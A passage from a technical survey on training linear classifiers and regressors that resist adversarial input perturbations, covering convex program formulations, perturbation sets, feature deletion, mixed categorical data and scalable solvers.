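The right-hand side doesn't depend on δ, so the inequality still holds when the attacker picks the δ that maximizes the left-hand side. Therefore f is convex, and averaging over the examples preserves convexity.

This argument doesn't require a formula for the attack, so it holds even when the perturbation set is a list of permitted word swaps or differs from example to example. But it doesn't show how to compute f.

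The other proof starts from the formula. The attacked margin, M(w, b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*, is a linear function minus a norm. Norms are convex by the triangle inequality, so M is concave, meaning that its value at a mixture of two points is at least the same mixture of its values there. Since h is non-increasing and convex,

h(M(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂)) ≤ h(λM(z₁) + (1 − λ)M(z₂)) ≤ λh(M(z₁)) + (1 − λ)h(M(z₂)).

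The left inequality holds because h never increases, and the right one holds because h is convex. For the squared loss in regression, the robust loss is (|r| + ε‖w‖*)², where r is the residual. This loss is also convex, because the sum in the brackets is convex and nonnegative, and squaring is convex and increasing on nonnegative numbers.

The squared loss violates the condition that h never increases. For labels of +1 and −1, it equals (1 − m)², where m is the margin, and so it rises once m exceeds 1. Substituting the attacked margin for m can then give a function that isn't convex and doesn't equal the robust loss. For example, with one feature, x = 0, b = 3, y = +1 and ε = 1, the substitution gives (|w| − 2)². This isn't convex, because it is 0 at w = 2 and w = −2 but 4 at w = 0. The true robust loss is (2 + |w|)², because the attacker would raise the score rather than lower it.

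### The programs written out

Convex solvers accept problems only in certain standard forms. Two substitutions bring the robust objective into these forms. The first replaces each example's loss with a new variable that must be at least as large as the loss, and the second replaces ‖w‖* with a variable t that must be at least ‖w‖*. Raising these variables above their minimums never lowers the objective, so the optimal value stays the same.

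For the hinge loss with ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A variable uⱼ stands for each absolute weight, and the problem is an LP:

minimise (1/n)(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

over w₁, …, w_d, b, u₁, …, u_d and ξ₁, …, ξₙ, subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε(u₁ + … + u_d) for every example i
- ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i
- −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j.

For the weights in the example, the smallest allowed u is (3, 2, 1), and the first constraint becomes ξ ≥ 1 − 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 0.4, as before.

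The LP has 2d + n + 1 variables and 2n + 2d inequalities. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels each, that is 11,569 variables and 21,568 inequalities. Without the formula, one could still write an LP, because some corner of the ℓ∞ ball is always a worst case, but it would need 2⁷⁸⁴ constraints per image, one for each corner. Both LPs are convex and have the same optimal weights, but only the one that uses the formula is small enough to solve.

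Training against attacks with an ℓ1 budget is also an LP. The dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so a single variable t with −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every j replaces all the uⱼ, and εt replaces ε(u₁ + … + u_d).

For ℓ2 attacks the program is an SOCP:

minimise (1/n)(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

over w, b, t and ξ₁, …, ξₙ, subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + εt for every example i
- ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i
- ‖w‖₂ ≤ t.

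Only the last constraint is nonlinear, and it appears once regardless of the number of examples. For an ellipsoid with matrix A, this constraint becomes ‖A^(1/2)w‖₂ ≤ t.

The logistic loss needs exponentials. The variable sᵢ must satisfy sᵢ ≥ log(1 + exp(εt − mᵢ)), where mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is the ordinary margin. Taking exponentials of both sides and dividing by exp(sᵢ) gives

exp(−sᵢ) + exp(εt − mᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ 1.

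Splitting the sum gives the program

minimise (1/n)(s₁ + … + sₙ)

over w, b, t, s, p and q, subject to

- pᵢ ≥ exp(εt − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − sᵢ) for every example i
- qᵢ ≥ exp(−sᵢ) for every example i
- pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ 1 for every example i
- ‖w‖* ≤ t.

Both exponential constraints are exponential cone constraints with β = 1. The exponential cone is the set of triples (α, β, γ) with β > 0 and α ≥ β exp(γ/β), together with its limit points. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, derive these constraints as part of a larger program and solve it with the commercial solver MOSEK. Their appendix reverses the signs of the attack term and the margin, so anyone implementing the program should use the signs above.

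For the squared loss in regression, sᵢ stands for the worst absolute residual:

minimise z

over w, b, t, z and s₁, …, sₙ, subject to

- sᵢ ≥ w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ + εt for every example i
- sᵢ ≥ yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b + εt for every example i
- ‖(s₁, …, sₙ)‖₂ ≤ z
- ‖w‖* ≤ t.

This is a conic quadratic program, also called an SOCP. Minimising z also minimises the robust mean squared error, which is z²/n. Under ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks, the norm constraint is linear, so one can also minimise the sum of the sᵢ² directly as a quadratic program.

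Few people convert these programs to standard form by hand. A modelling tool such as the Python package CVXPY accepts the closed-form objective almost unchanged and does the conversion automatically. This works well for small and medium problems, but Ribeiro and colleagues found general-purpose solvers too slow for problems with very many features, and developed specialised methods.

### The maximum-margin classifier

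Training data are separable if some halfspace classifies every example correctly. There are then usually many such halfspaces, and a natural choice is the one that can withstand the largest attack on every training example. The certified radius of an example is its margin divided by ‖w‖*, so this choice solves

maximise over w and b: minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖*.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so one can fix the smallest margin at 1. The ratio is then 1/‖w‖*, and the problem becomes

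minimise ‖w‖* subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

The inequality is enough, because if every margin were above 1, shrinking w and b would reduce the norm of w. For ℓ2 attacks, the program is the original support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. For other attacks, it does the same with distance measured in the attacker's norm. The maximum-margin classifier in that norm therefore has the largest certified radius, which we write as ρ.

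The norm can change which classifier is best, even with two training examples. Let (3, 1) have label +1 and (−3, −1) have label −1. By symmetry the best offset is 0. The table gives the certified radius of three classifiers that classify both points correctly.

| Weights | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

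Each classifier is the best possible for one norm. The largest number in each column is half the distance between the two points in that norm. No classifier can do better, because an attacker who can move each point that far can make them coincide. Under ℓ∞, the best classifier ignores the second feature, since an attacker can change it by more than it separates the classes. Under ℓ1, the attacker has to divide the budget between the features, so the best classifier uses both equally.

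Adversarial training with the hinge loss is related to margin maximisation but not identical to it. If a classifier has certified radius r on the training data, its smallest margin after the attack is (r − ε)‖w‖*. When r is greater than ε, multiplying w and b by a large enough number raises every attacked margin to at least 1, which makes the robust hinge loss zero. When r is at most ε, some attacked margin is zero or negative, and rescaling cannot make it positive. The optimal loss is therefore zero exactly when ε < ρ, and every classifier whose radius exceeds ε can reach it by rescaling.

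With the two training points and an ℓ∞ budget of 2.2, the weights (1, 0) and (3, 1) both reach zero loss after rescaling, but (1, 1) can't. As the budget approaches 3, only classifiers close to (1, 0) still can. To get the largest possible radius on separable data, a defender should therefore solve the minimum-norm problem directly, because adversarial training at a smaller budget may return any classifier that is robust at that budget.

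The logistic loss behaves differently because it never reaches zero. When ε < ρ, scaling up a classifier that withstands the attack keeps lowering the loss, so the program has no minimiser and the weights grow until the solver stops. Ordinary logistic regression has the same problem on separable data. Limiting ‖w‖* fixes it. The problem also disappears when ε > ρ and both classes are present, because every nonzero (w, b) then has at least one negative attacked margin. Scaling up eventually raises the loss, so a minimiser exists.

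### What the optimum guarantees

When a minimiser exists, the solver returns weights and an offset that minimise the average robust loss on the training data over all linear predictors, up to numerical tolerance. Most solvers for LPs and cone programs also compute a lower bound on the optimal value, so the user can check how close the answer is to optimal. Adversarial training of a neural network normally provides neither a guarantee of global optimality nor such a bound.

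The optimum also gives an upper bound on the robust training error. An example whose margin an attack can bring to zero or below has a robust hinge loss of at least 1, so the average robust hinge loss is at least the share of such examples. If the average is 0.08, an attacker can cause errors on at most 8% of the training data. The logistic loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 when the margin is zero or negative, so an average robust logistic loss of 0.08 gives a weaker bound of about 11.5%.

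These bounds can be loose. The example with attacked margin 0.6 adds 0.4 to the total hinge loss even though the attack fails, and one example far on the wrong side of the boundary can add much more than 1. After training, the certified radii give the exact robust error, so the bound is no longer needed. But we can't tell from them whether another halfspace has a lower robust error, and finding the lowest is in general much harder.

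A bound for ℓ∞ attacks of size ε also covers ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks of the same size, because any δ with ℓ2 or ℓ1 length at most ε changes no feature by more than ε. But a bound for ℓ2 attacks of size ε covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to size ε/√d, which is ε/28 for 784 pixels.

None of this applies directly to new data. Khim and Loh bound the difference for losses that lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the margin, such as the hinge loss capped at 1. Suppose every input has ℓ2 length at most B, and the weights satisfy ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂ and ‖w‖* ≤ M*. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the n training examples, the expected robust loss on new data exceeds the average on the training data by at most

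2M₂B/√n + εM*/√n + 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

Only the middle term comes from the attacker. For 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1, B is at most 28, and ‖w‖₁ is at most 28 times ‖w‖₂. With B = 28 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the first term is 56M₂/√n and the attacker adds at most 2.8M₂/√n, a twentieth as much. By this bound, an attacker hardly increases the amount of data needed, although the robust training loss may be much higher than the ordinary one.

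With little data, the bound is almost uninformative. At η = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.16 for 690 examples and 0.83 for 24, and the largest possible loss is 1. Selvi and colleagues trained on ten public datasets with between 24 and 690 training examples and measured errors on separate test data under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.05. Adversarially trained logistic regression had lower error than ordinary logistic regression. Methods that also guarded against an unrepresentative training sample had even lower error, which suggests that part of the remaining error came from overfitting.

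## Perturbation sets other than norm balls

The training programs so far depend on the attacker only through the largest drop in margin that an allowed change can cause. For a norm ball this drop is ε‖w‖*, but many real limits on the attacker are not norm balls. A spammer may be able to add words to an email but not remove any, a patient's record may lack some test results, and a blood group can change only into another blood group.

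### The support function

Let U be the set of allowed perturbations. Its support function S takes a vector v and returns the largest value of v·δ over all δ in U. The attacker wants to make y(w·δ) as low as possible, so the margin after the worst attack is

y(w·x + b) − S(−yw).

If U is a norm ball, S(−yw) is ε‖w‖* for both labels. If U is not symmetric about the origin, S(−yw) can depend on the label. Suppose the weights are (3, −2, 1), as in the earlier example, and an attacker can raise each feature by up to 0.4 but can't lower any. The attacker can reduce the margin of an example with label +1 by at most 0.8, by raising the second feature, and that of an example with label −1 by at most 1.6, by raising the first and third.

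The robust hinge and logistic losses remain convex in w and b for any perturbation set. The worst case is also easy to compute for some combinations of attacks. In the example, an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.6, and an ℓ1 change of 0.4 lowers it by 1.2. An attacker who can make only one of these changes lowers the margin by the larger amount, 1.2, and one who can make both lowers it by the sum, 1.8.

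No such simple rule exists for an attacker who must respect two limits at once, but if the limits are linear, we can use linear programming duality to compute S and train against it.

### Turning a polyhedron into constraints

A polyhedron is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Write them as Gδ ≤ g, where G has one row per inequality, and suppose that the set is bounded and not empty. Computing S(v) is then an LP in δ, and every LP has a dual, which here is

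minimise g·λ subject to Gᵀλ = v and λ ≥ 0.

Any λ that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on the attacker's gain, because v·δ = λ·(Gδ) ≤ λ·g for every allowed δ. The smallest such bound equals S(v) by linear programming duality.

The dual helps because it is a minimum. A constraint of the form "ξ is at least the maximum over δ" must hold for every δ, which can mean infinitely many conditions. With the dual in its place, the constraint holds as soon as one suitable λ exists, so λ can become one more unknown in the training program. For the hinge loss, the program is

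minimise (1/n)(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

over w, b, ξ, λ⁺ and λ⁻, subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + g·λ⁺ for every example with label +1
- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + g·λ⁻ for every example with label −1
- Gᵀλ⁺ = −w and Gᵀλ⁻ = w
- ξ, λ⁺ and λ⁻ have no negative entries.

A set defined by k inequalities adds 2k variables and 2d equations, however many examples there are. If the allowed changes depend on the input, as they do when pixels must stay between 0 and 1, each example needs its own λ.

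Suppose the attacker in the example may change each feature by at most 0.4 and all three by at most 0.6 in total. The best attack lowers the first feature by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.2, so the margin falls by 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. Because this set is symmetric, the dual simplifies to one nonnegative variable p for the limit on total change and one nonnegative variable qⱼ for the limit on each feature j. If p + qⱼ ≥ |wⱼ| for every feature, the margin can fall by at most 0.6p + 0.4(q₁ + q₂ + q₃).

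| p | Smallest allowed q | Bound on the fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2, 1) | 2.4 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1.8 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.8 |

The first row gives the bound from the per-feature limits alone, and the last row gives the bound from the limit on the total alone. The best value of p lies between the values in these two rows, and its bound equals the most damage the attacker can do. In training, p and q are unknowns, and −(p + qⱼ) ≤ wⱼ ≤ p + qⱼ replaces the condition on |wⱼ|.

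### Deleted and corrupted features

The robust classifier of Globerson and Roweis assumed that an attacker could delete any K features. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, gave each feature j a value vⱼ and let the attacker delete any features whose total value is at most N. At least P then survives, where P is the total value of all features minus N. For every example i and every set J of features that the attacker can leave intact, they required

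yᵢ(b + Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ over j in J) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ,

where V(J) is the total value of J. The required margin is 1 when the attacker uses the whole budget and higher when more features survive. The program minimises the average ξᵢ and keeps every weight between −C and C.

Written out, this LP is far too large. With 784 pixels of value 1 and N = 10, it has more than 10²² constraints per image. For fixed weights, finding the worst J is a knapsack problem, which Dekel and colleagues relaxed by letting features survive in part. The relaxed problem is an LP, and its dual replaces all the constraints on J with

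- Pλᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ + yᵢb ≥ −ξᵢ for every example i
- yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P ≥ λᵢvⱼ − αᵢⱼ for every example i and feature j,

where no λᵢ or αᵢⱼ may be negative. The numbers of variables and constraints are now proportional to nd.

If every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, the smaller program is exact, because the attacker never gains from deleting a fraction of a feature. With other values, the relaxation gives the attacker more power than the real one has, so the program somewhat overestimates the worst-case loss. For inputs of norm at most 1, its optimal loss exceeds the true optimum by at most C.

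If each feature in the example has value 1 and the attacker can delete one, deleting the first leaves a score of 0. The program requires a score of 1, so the loss is 1. The dual variables λ = 0.5 and α = (0, 2, 0) prove that no other deletion causes a larger loss. They satisfy the second condition for every feature, and the first condition becomes −1 ≥ −ξ, which holds when ξ = 1.

The cap on individual weights spreads the classifier's weight over many features, so no deletion removes too much of the evidence. Training against ℓ∞ attacks has the opposite effect because it favours sparse weights. A defence against one of these attacks may therefore leave a classifier more exposed to the other.

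Dekel and colleagues also considered corruption, in which random noise replaces N features chosen by the attacker. If the noise has mean zero and lies between −1 and 1, it typically moves the score by on the order of C√N. With C = 1, N = 100 and no offset, a margin of about 30 on the intact features keeps the extra error from the noise below 1%. This guarantee requires that the attacker choose only which features to corrupt, because an attacker who also chose their values could move the score by 100.

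The first experiment used 1,000 synthetic examples with 20 ordinary features. A fifth of the labels were flipped at random, and two features that copied the resulting labels were then added. With both copies deleted at test time, a support vector machine had an error of 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put essentially all its weight on them. The LP classifier, in which the copies were assigned ten times the value of the other features, had an error of 22%, near the best possible.

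They then tested their methods on four real datasets: tumour measurements, spam and two collections of handwritten digits. The methods beat the support vector machine in every test except corruption of the tumour data, where all methods did about equally well. The new methods did no better than Globerson and Roweis's earlier classifier on tumours and spam, but clearly better on digits, where many pixels carry overlapping information.

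Part of the advantage on digits may come from better information about the attacker. Dekel and colleagues set the feature values by how informative each pixel was, and these values counted against the simulated attacker's limit. The earlier method instead counts every deletion equally. When they set all values to 1 on one of the digit collections, even a small N ruined every classifier. The simulated attacker also chose deletions greedily, which isn't always optimal when values differ, so the true worst-case errors may be somewhat higher than reported.

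Solving the LP takes time proportional to nd² in practice, even with a solver written for its structure, and training on the larger digit collection required a server with 16 GB of memory. Dekel and colleagues therefore also adapted the Perceptron, which corrects the weights one example at a time. Their version caps each weight at C after every correction and averages the weights at the end. It uses very little memory and did better than the LP against corruption but worse against deletion.

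### When a separation oracle is enough

Some perturbation sets have no short description by inequalities. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that a separation oracle for the set is enough for efficient training, assuming that some halfspace classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. The oracle takes a point and either confirms that it lies in the set or returns a hyperplane with the point on one side and the set on the other. For a box, the oracle only has to check each coordinate, and any coordinate out of range gives the hyperplane.

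Let U(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can turn x into. For simplicity, the halfspaces here have no offset. U(x) need not be convex, and could be a finite list of reworded emails. If a halfspace gives every point in U(x) the correct sign, it also gives every weighted average of those points the correct sign. Replacing U(x) with its convex hull, the set of all such averages, therefore does not change which halfspaces are robust.

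Certifying a given w on an example (x, y) means either proving that w classifies every allowed input correctly or finding one that it misclassifies. The misclassified inputs, those with y(w·z) ≤ 0, form a half-space, so the certifier has to find a point in the intersection of this half-space and U(x) or show that the intersection is empty. Both sets are convex and have separation oracles. The oracle for U(x) is given, and the one for the half-space checks the sign of y(w·z) and uses yw as the normal to the separating hyperplane. The ellipsoid method, described below, can then search the intersection.

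The certifier provides a separation oracle for the set of good weights, those that are robust on every training example. This set is convex. The oracle tests a candidate w by running the certifier on each example. If w passes on all of them, it is good. If w fails on one, the certifier returns a perturbed version z of that example, with label y, for which y(w·z) ≤ 0. Every good w′ satisfies y(w′·z) > 0, so z defines a hyperplane that separates w from all the good weights.

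Suppose the attacker may delete up to two features of x = (1, 0.5, 1), which has label +1. The certifier rejects the weights (3, −2, 1) because deleting the first and third features leaves z = (0, 0.5, 0), with score −1. Good weights must give z a positive score, so this failure rules out every candidate whose second weight is zero or negative. Similar failures rule out candidates whose first or third weight is zero or negative. The remaining candidates have three positive weights, and all of them are good.

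The ellipsoid method starts this search with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a good w and tests its centre. If the centre fails, the hyperplane shows which half to discard, and the method then tests the centre of the smallest ellipsoid containing the other half. The volume shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, so the search needs O(d²b) queries, where d is the dimension and b is the bit length, the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the data.

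The total running time is polynomial in n, d and b, but the result is theoretical and the algorithm is impractical. Each query can run the certifier on all n examples, and each certificate may need O(d²b) calls to the oracle for U(x), for a total of O(nd⁴b²) oracle calls. For 784 pixels, d⁴ alone is about 4 × 10¹¹. With norm balls, the closed-form attack replaces the inner search and avoids most of this computation.

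Replacing a perturbation set with its convex hull doesn't always make the problem easy, because it still requires an efficient oracle for the hull. For the spammer who can make only whole changes with unequal costs, such an oracle could be used to solve the knapsack problem efficiently, and that problem is NP-hard.

Montasser and colleagues also proved a converse. If a fast procedure can tell, for any halfspace, whether it misclassifies any point in a convex set U(x), then one can build a fast approximate separation oracle for U(x), which may wrongly accept points just outside the set. Given a point z, the construction looks for a halfspace that labels all of U(x) positive and z negative. The procedure can check the first condition for any candidate, and a known method turns these yes-or-no checks into the approximate separating hyperplanes that the ellipsoid method uses to search the space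 of halfspaces. If the search finds a suitable halfspace, its boundary separates z from U(x). Otherwise, z lies in U(x) or very near it.

Computing the robust error is therefore about as hard as separating points from the attacker's set. The converse concerns only evaluating halfspaces, so it doesn't rule out a training method that finds good weights for some set without being able to compute the robust error of an arbitrary halfspace. The positive result also assumes that a perfectly robust halfspace exists, which is usually false when labels are noisy.

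### Categorical and mixed features

Many datasets mix numbers with categories such as occupation or blood group. Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, trained logistic regression on such data against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball, so the attacker has one budget for the whole dataset rather than one per example. Changing a categorical feature costs 1, whatever the new category, and changing the numerical features costs the norm of the change. Leaving aside changes to the labels, which they also allow at a price, the program is

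minimise λε + (1/n)(r₁ + … + rₙ)

over w, b, λ ≥ 0 and r, subject to

- (log loss of example i with categories z) − λ × (number of categories changed) ≤ rᵢ, for every example i and every combination of categories z
- ‖w_num‖* ≤ λ, where w_num contains the weights of the numerical features.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of budget, and rᵢ is the highest loss the attacker can cause on example i after subtracting the penalty for the changes. The program is convex, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion combinations, and each combination adds a constraint for every example.

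The log loss still allows a polynomial-time solution, because it always rises as the margin falls. To find the worst way to change exactly k categorical features, the attacker picks the most harmful new category for each feature, ranks the features by how much these changes lower the margin, and changes the top k. The most violated constraint for an example must correspond to the worst choice for some k, so thirty features require 31 checks instead of a billion.

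For instance, suppose λ is 0.5 and an example has margin 1 and three categorical features whose worst changes lower the margin by 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Features changed | Margin | Log loss | Log loss minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 2.58 | 1.08 |

The attacker changes two features, and the program requires rᵢ ≥ 1.13. If the current solution has a smaller rᵢ, this row gives the most violated constraint.

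These checks form a separation oracle, so the ellipsoid method solves the whole program to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. For arbitrary loss functions the problem is strongly NP-hard, even with a single example and no numerical features. *It's All in the Mix* (Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2023) extended the polynomial-time result to regression and to a wide range of convex losses. When either raising or lowering the score can increase the loss, the method ranks the changes twice, once for each direction.

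Both papers replace the ellipsoid method with constraint generation, which has no polynomial-time guarantee but is much faster in practice. It solves the program with only a few of the constraints, finds the ones that the solution violates most, adds them and solves again. Each solution gives a lower bound on the true optimum, and raising the rᵢ enough to remove the violations gives an upper bound. The process stops when the two bounds meet.

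Treating categories as ordinary numbers allows the worst-case distribution to include impossible values. Selvi and colleagues tried this with a single feature that takes only the values −1 and +1. With 250 examples, the worst-case distribution moved a probability of two in a million to the value 15,312. The log loss is nearly linear for very wrong predictions, so moving a tiny probability very far is an effective way to raise the expected loss within the perturbation budget. Guarding against such impossible data shrank the estimated weight far below its true value.

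Replacing the categories by their convex hull allows only the permitted values and the points between them. Belbasi and colleagues showed that, with a suitable distance, the resulting program is equivalent to the original. Efficient versions exist only for piecewise linear losses, and constraint generation was substantially faster in their tests. They also showed that, for a large enough budget, no penalty on the weights makes the penalised ordinary loss equivalent to the mixed-feature problem.

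A robust method from Selvi and colleagues had or tied for the lowest test error on 12 of 14 public datasets with only categorical features, counting the best of four robust variants on each dataset. One large gain was on 148 lymph-node records, where the error fell from 21.2% for ordinary logistic regression to 16.7%, although a Lasso penalty alone reached 17.4%. On 226 hearing-disorder records, robustness alone reduced the error only from 14.2% to 14.0%, while the Lasso alone reduced it to 3.1% and the two together to 2.8%. The experiments used unperturbed test data, so these results concern overfitting rather than resistance to an attacker.

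The methods were slow to train. Without the Lasso penalty, their average training times ranged from about 4 seconds to 73 minutes, compared with less than 9 seconds for ordinary logistic regression on every dataset.

Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, made training faster and gave each feature its own penalty for being altered, with smaller penalties for features likely to change between training and use. When penalties differ, the total depends on which features are altered as well as how many, so ranking by harm no longer finds the worst combination. Sun and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, going through the features one at a time and recording the most harmful choice for each total penalty reached so far.

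One can draw these records as a network in which each path is a combination of categories and the longest path is the worst combination. Finding the longest path is an LP. As with the polyhedron, its dual replaces a maximum over exponentially many choices with a modest number of extra variables and constraints, and a solver can handle the resulting problem in a single run. The table gives average training times in seconds. The constraint-generation method, from Selvi and colleagues, requires equal costs.

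| Dataset | Examples | Categorical features | Constraint generation | Network, equal costs | Network, whole-number costs | Network, costs to one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shoppers | 12,330 | 3 | 8,395 | 21 | 24 | 33 |
| Nursery applications | 12,960 | 8 | 11,361 | 97 | 225 | 1,594 |
| Hearing disorders | 226 | 62 | 826 | 83 | 142 | 5,392 |
| Heart scans | 267 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 142 |

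The speed-up is 408-fold on the online shoppers data but less than twofold on the heart scan data. Finer-grained costs produce more distinct totals and therefore a larger network, so rounding matters a lot for data with 62 categorical features.

Sun and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,000 randomly altered copies of each test set. The average error in the predicted probabilities was up to 36% lower than with the equal-cost model, and the error on the worst copy was up to 42% lower. These are the largest improvements across many settings, and in the main tests the alterations followed the same probabilities used to set the costs. Sun and colleagues report that the method still did well when those probabilities were somewhat wrong. Too large a budget made the model overcautious and its predictions worse.

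## Solving the training problem at scale

The two obvious ways to solve the training programs above are to use a general-purpose convex solver or to run gradient descent on the closed-form loss. Both become slow with tens of thousands of features, as in genetics.

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) described the convex optimisation as "still quite inefficient" and called for tailored solvers like those that made the Lasso popular. Ribeiro and colleagues later estimated that, for regression with n examples and d features, one iteration of CVXPY's default solver takes about 4n(n + d)² operations. A method that exploits a small n needs about n²d. For the wheat data, with 504 plant lines and 55,067 genetic markers, the totals are about 6 trillion and 14 billion operations, respectively.

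### Why plain gradient descent is slow

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. One step on the closed-form loss takes only about nd operations, but under ℓ∞ attacks the loss contains ε‖w‖₁, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. The slope of ε|wⱼ| is +ε just above zero and −ε just below it, however close wⱼ is to zero. A weight whose optimal value is zero therefore keeps jumping across zero unless the steps shrink. With shrinking steps, the guaranteed bound on the gap between the current loss and the minimum falls only as 1/√k after k steps, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. Training on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method has the same problem, because for a linear predictor it is the same algorithm. The ℓ2 norm causes less trouble because it has a kink only where all the weights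 are zero.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied adversarial training with a constant step size and the logistic loss, on data for which some halfspace withstands the attack. On any fixed dataset of this kind, the loss after k steps falls roughly as 1/k, but the constant factor depends on the data and can be arbitrarily large. For any large enough T, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive value, whatever the step size.

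The dataset has a single example. One feature has the value 2, and 16T⁴ others have the value 1/(4T²), where T is the number of gradient descent steps. This value is less than the attacker's budget. The best weights ignore the tiny features, but gradient descent gives each of them a small weight that flips back and forth around zero. Together, these weights let the attacker reduce the margin by more than the large feature adds to it. With a budget of 1, making gradient descent fail for 100 steps takes 1.6 billion features, so this dataset is unlikely to occur in practice. The same flipping can still slow training on real data with many weak features.

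The direction of the weights can converge even more slowly. For one dataset with two examples and two features, Feng and Paudice proved that the distance from the final direction after k steps shrinks as ln ln k / ln k, a ratio that is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

### Classification: moving the norm into a constraint

Ribeiro and colleagues remove the kink from the loss by giving the norm its own variable t, as in the cone programs:

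minimise over w and t: (1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ct) subject to ct ≥ ε‖w‖*.

The constant c > 0 sets the scale of t, and the optimal weights are the same as before. (An offset b would appear only in the loss.) The new loss is smooth, so its gradient changes at a rate of at most some L. The kink is now in the constraint, which defines a cone in the space of w and t.

Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point of the cone. Suppose the gradient step ends at a point (w̃, t̃) outside the cone. For ℓ2 attacks, the nearest point is

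t = ε(c‖w̃‖₂ + εt̃)/(ε² + c²), w = (ct/(ε‖w̃‖₂)) w̃,

or the origin if this t is negative. Computing it takes about d operations. For ℓ∞ attacks, where the constraint contains ‖w‖₁, the projection subtracts the same amount from every absolute weight and stops at zero:

wⱼ = sign(w̃ⱼ) max(|w̃ⱼ| − ελ, 0), t = t̃ + cλ.

The number λ is the one that puts the result exactly on the boundary of the cone, so it solves

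Σⱼ max(|w̃ⱼ| − ελ, 0) = (c/ε)(t̃ + cλ).

The left side falls as λ grows and the right side rises. Sorting the absolute weights is enough to find the λ where they meet, and takes about d log d operations. If the right side is still negative when the left side reaches zero, the nearest point is again the origin. The paper's main text omits the factor c/ε from this equation, but the appendix derivation includes it.

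For example, let ε = c = 1 and suppose a gradient step gives w̃ = (3, −2, 1) and t̃ = 2. This point is outside the cone because ‖w̃‖₁ = 6, which exceeds t̃. Taking λ = 1 gives w = (2, −1, 0) and t = 3, which satisfies t = ‖w‖₁ and sets the smallest weight to exactly zero. The ℓ2 projection of the same point shrinks all three weights by the same factor, to (2.30, −1.53, 0.77).

The step size depends on L. For the logistic loss, L is at most half the larger of c² and λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Setting c to √λ_max therefore makes 2/λ_max a safe step size. The paper's default c is too large for this bound. A line search avoids the issue by starting with a large step and halving it until the loss falls by as much as a smooth function should.

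Smoothness also allows accelerated methods, which add momentum by continuing some way in the direction of the previous step before computing the next gradient. The table compares the guarantees for ℓ∞ attacks, leaving out constants.

| Method | Operations per step | Gap to the minimum after k steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the closed-form loss | nd | 1/√k |
| Projected gradient descent | nd + d log d | 1/k |
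| Accelerated projected gradient descent | nd + d log d | 1/k² |
| Projected descent, one random example per step | d + d log d | 1/√k |
| The same with variance reduction (SAGA) | d + d log d | 1/k |

If all the constants were 1, reducing the gap to 0.0001 would take 100 million steps at the first rate, 10,000 at the second and 100 at the third. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs are often faster.

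The last two methods use one random example per step, which makes each step quick but noisy. The noise doesn't fade as the weights approach the optimum, so the basic version must keep reducing its step size. SAGA stores the latest gradient of every example and uses the stored values to cancel most of the noise, so it can keep a constant step size. In a test on the MNIST digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, its gap appeared to shrink by a constant factor with each pass through the data, which is faster than guaranteed. But SAGA projects after every example, so one pass through MNIST takes 60,000 projections, compared with one for the methods that use the full gradient.

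### Regression: a sequence of ridge regressions

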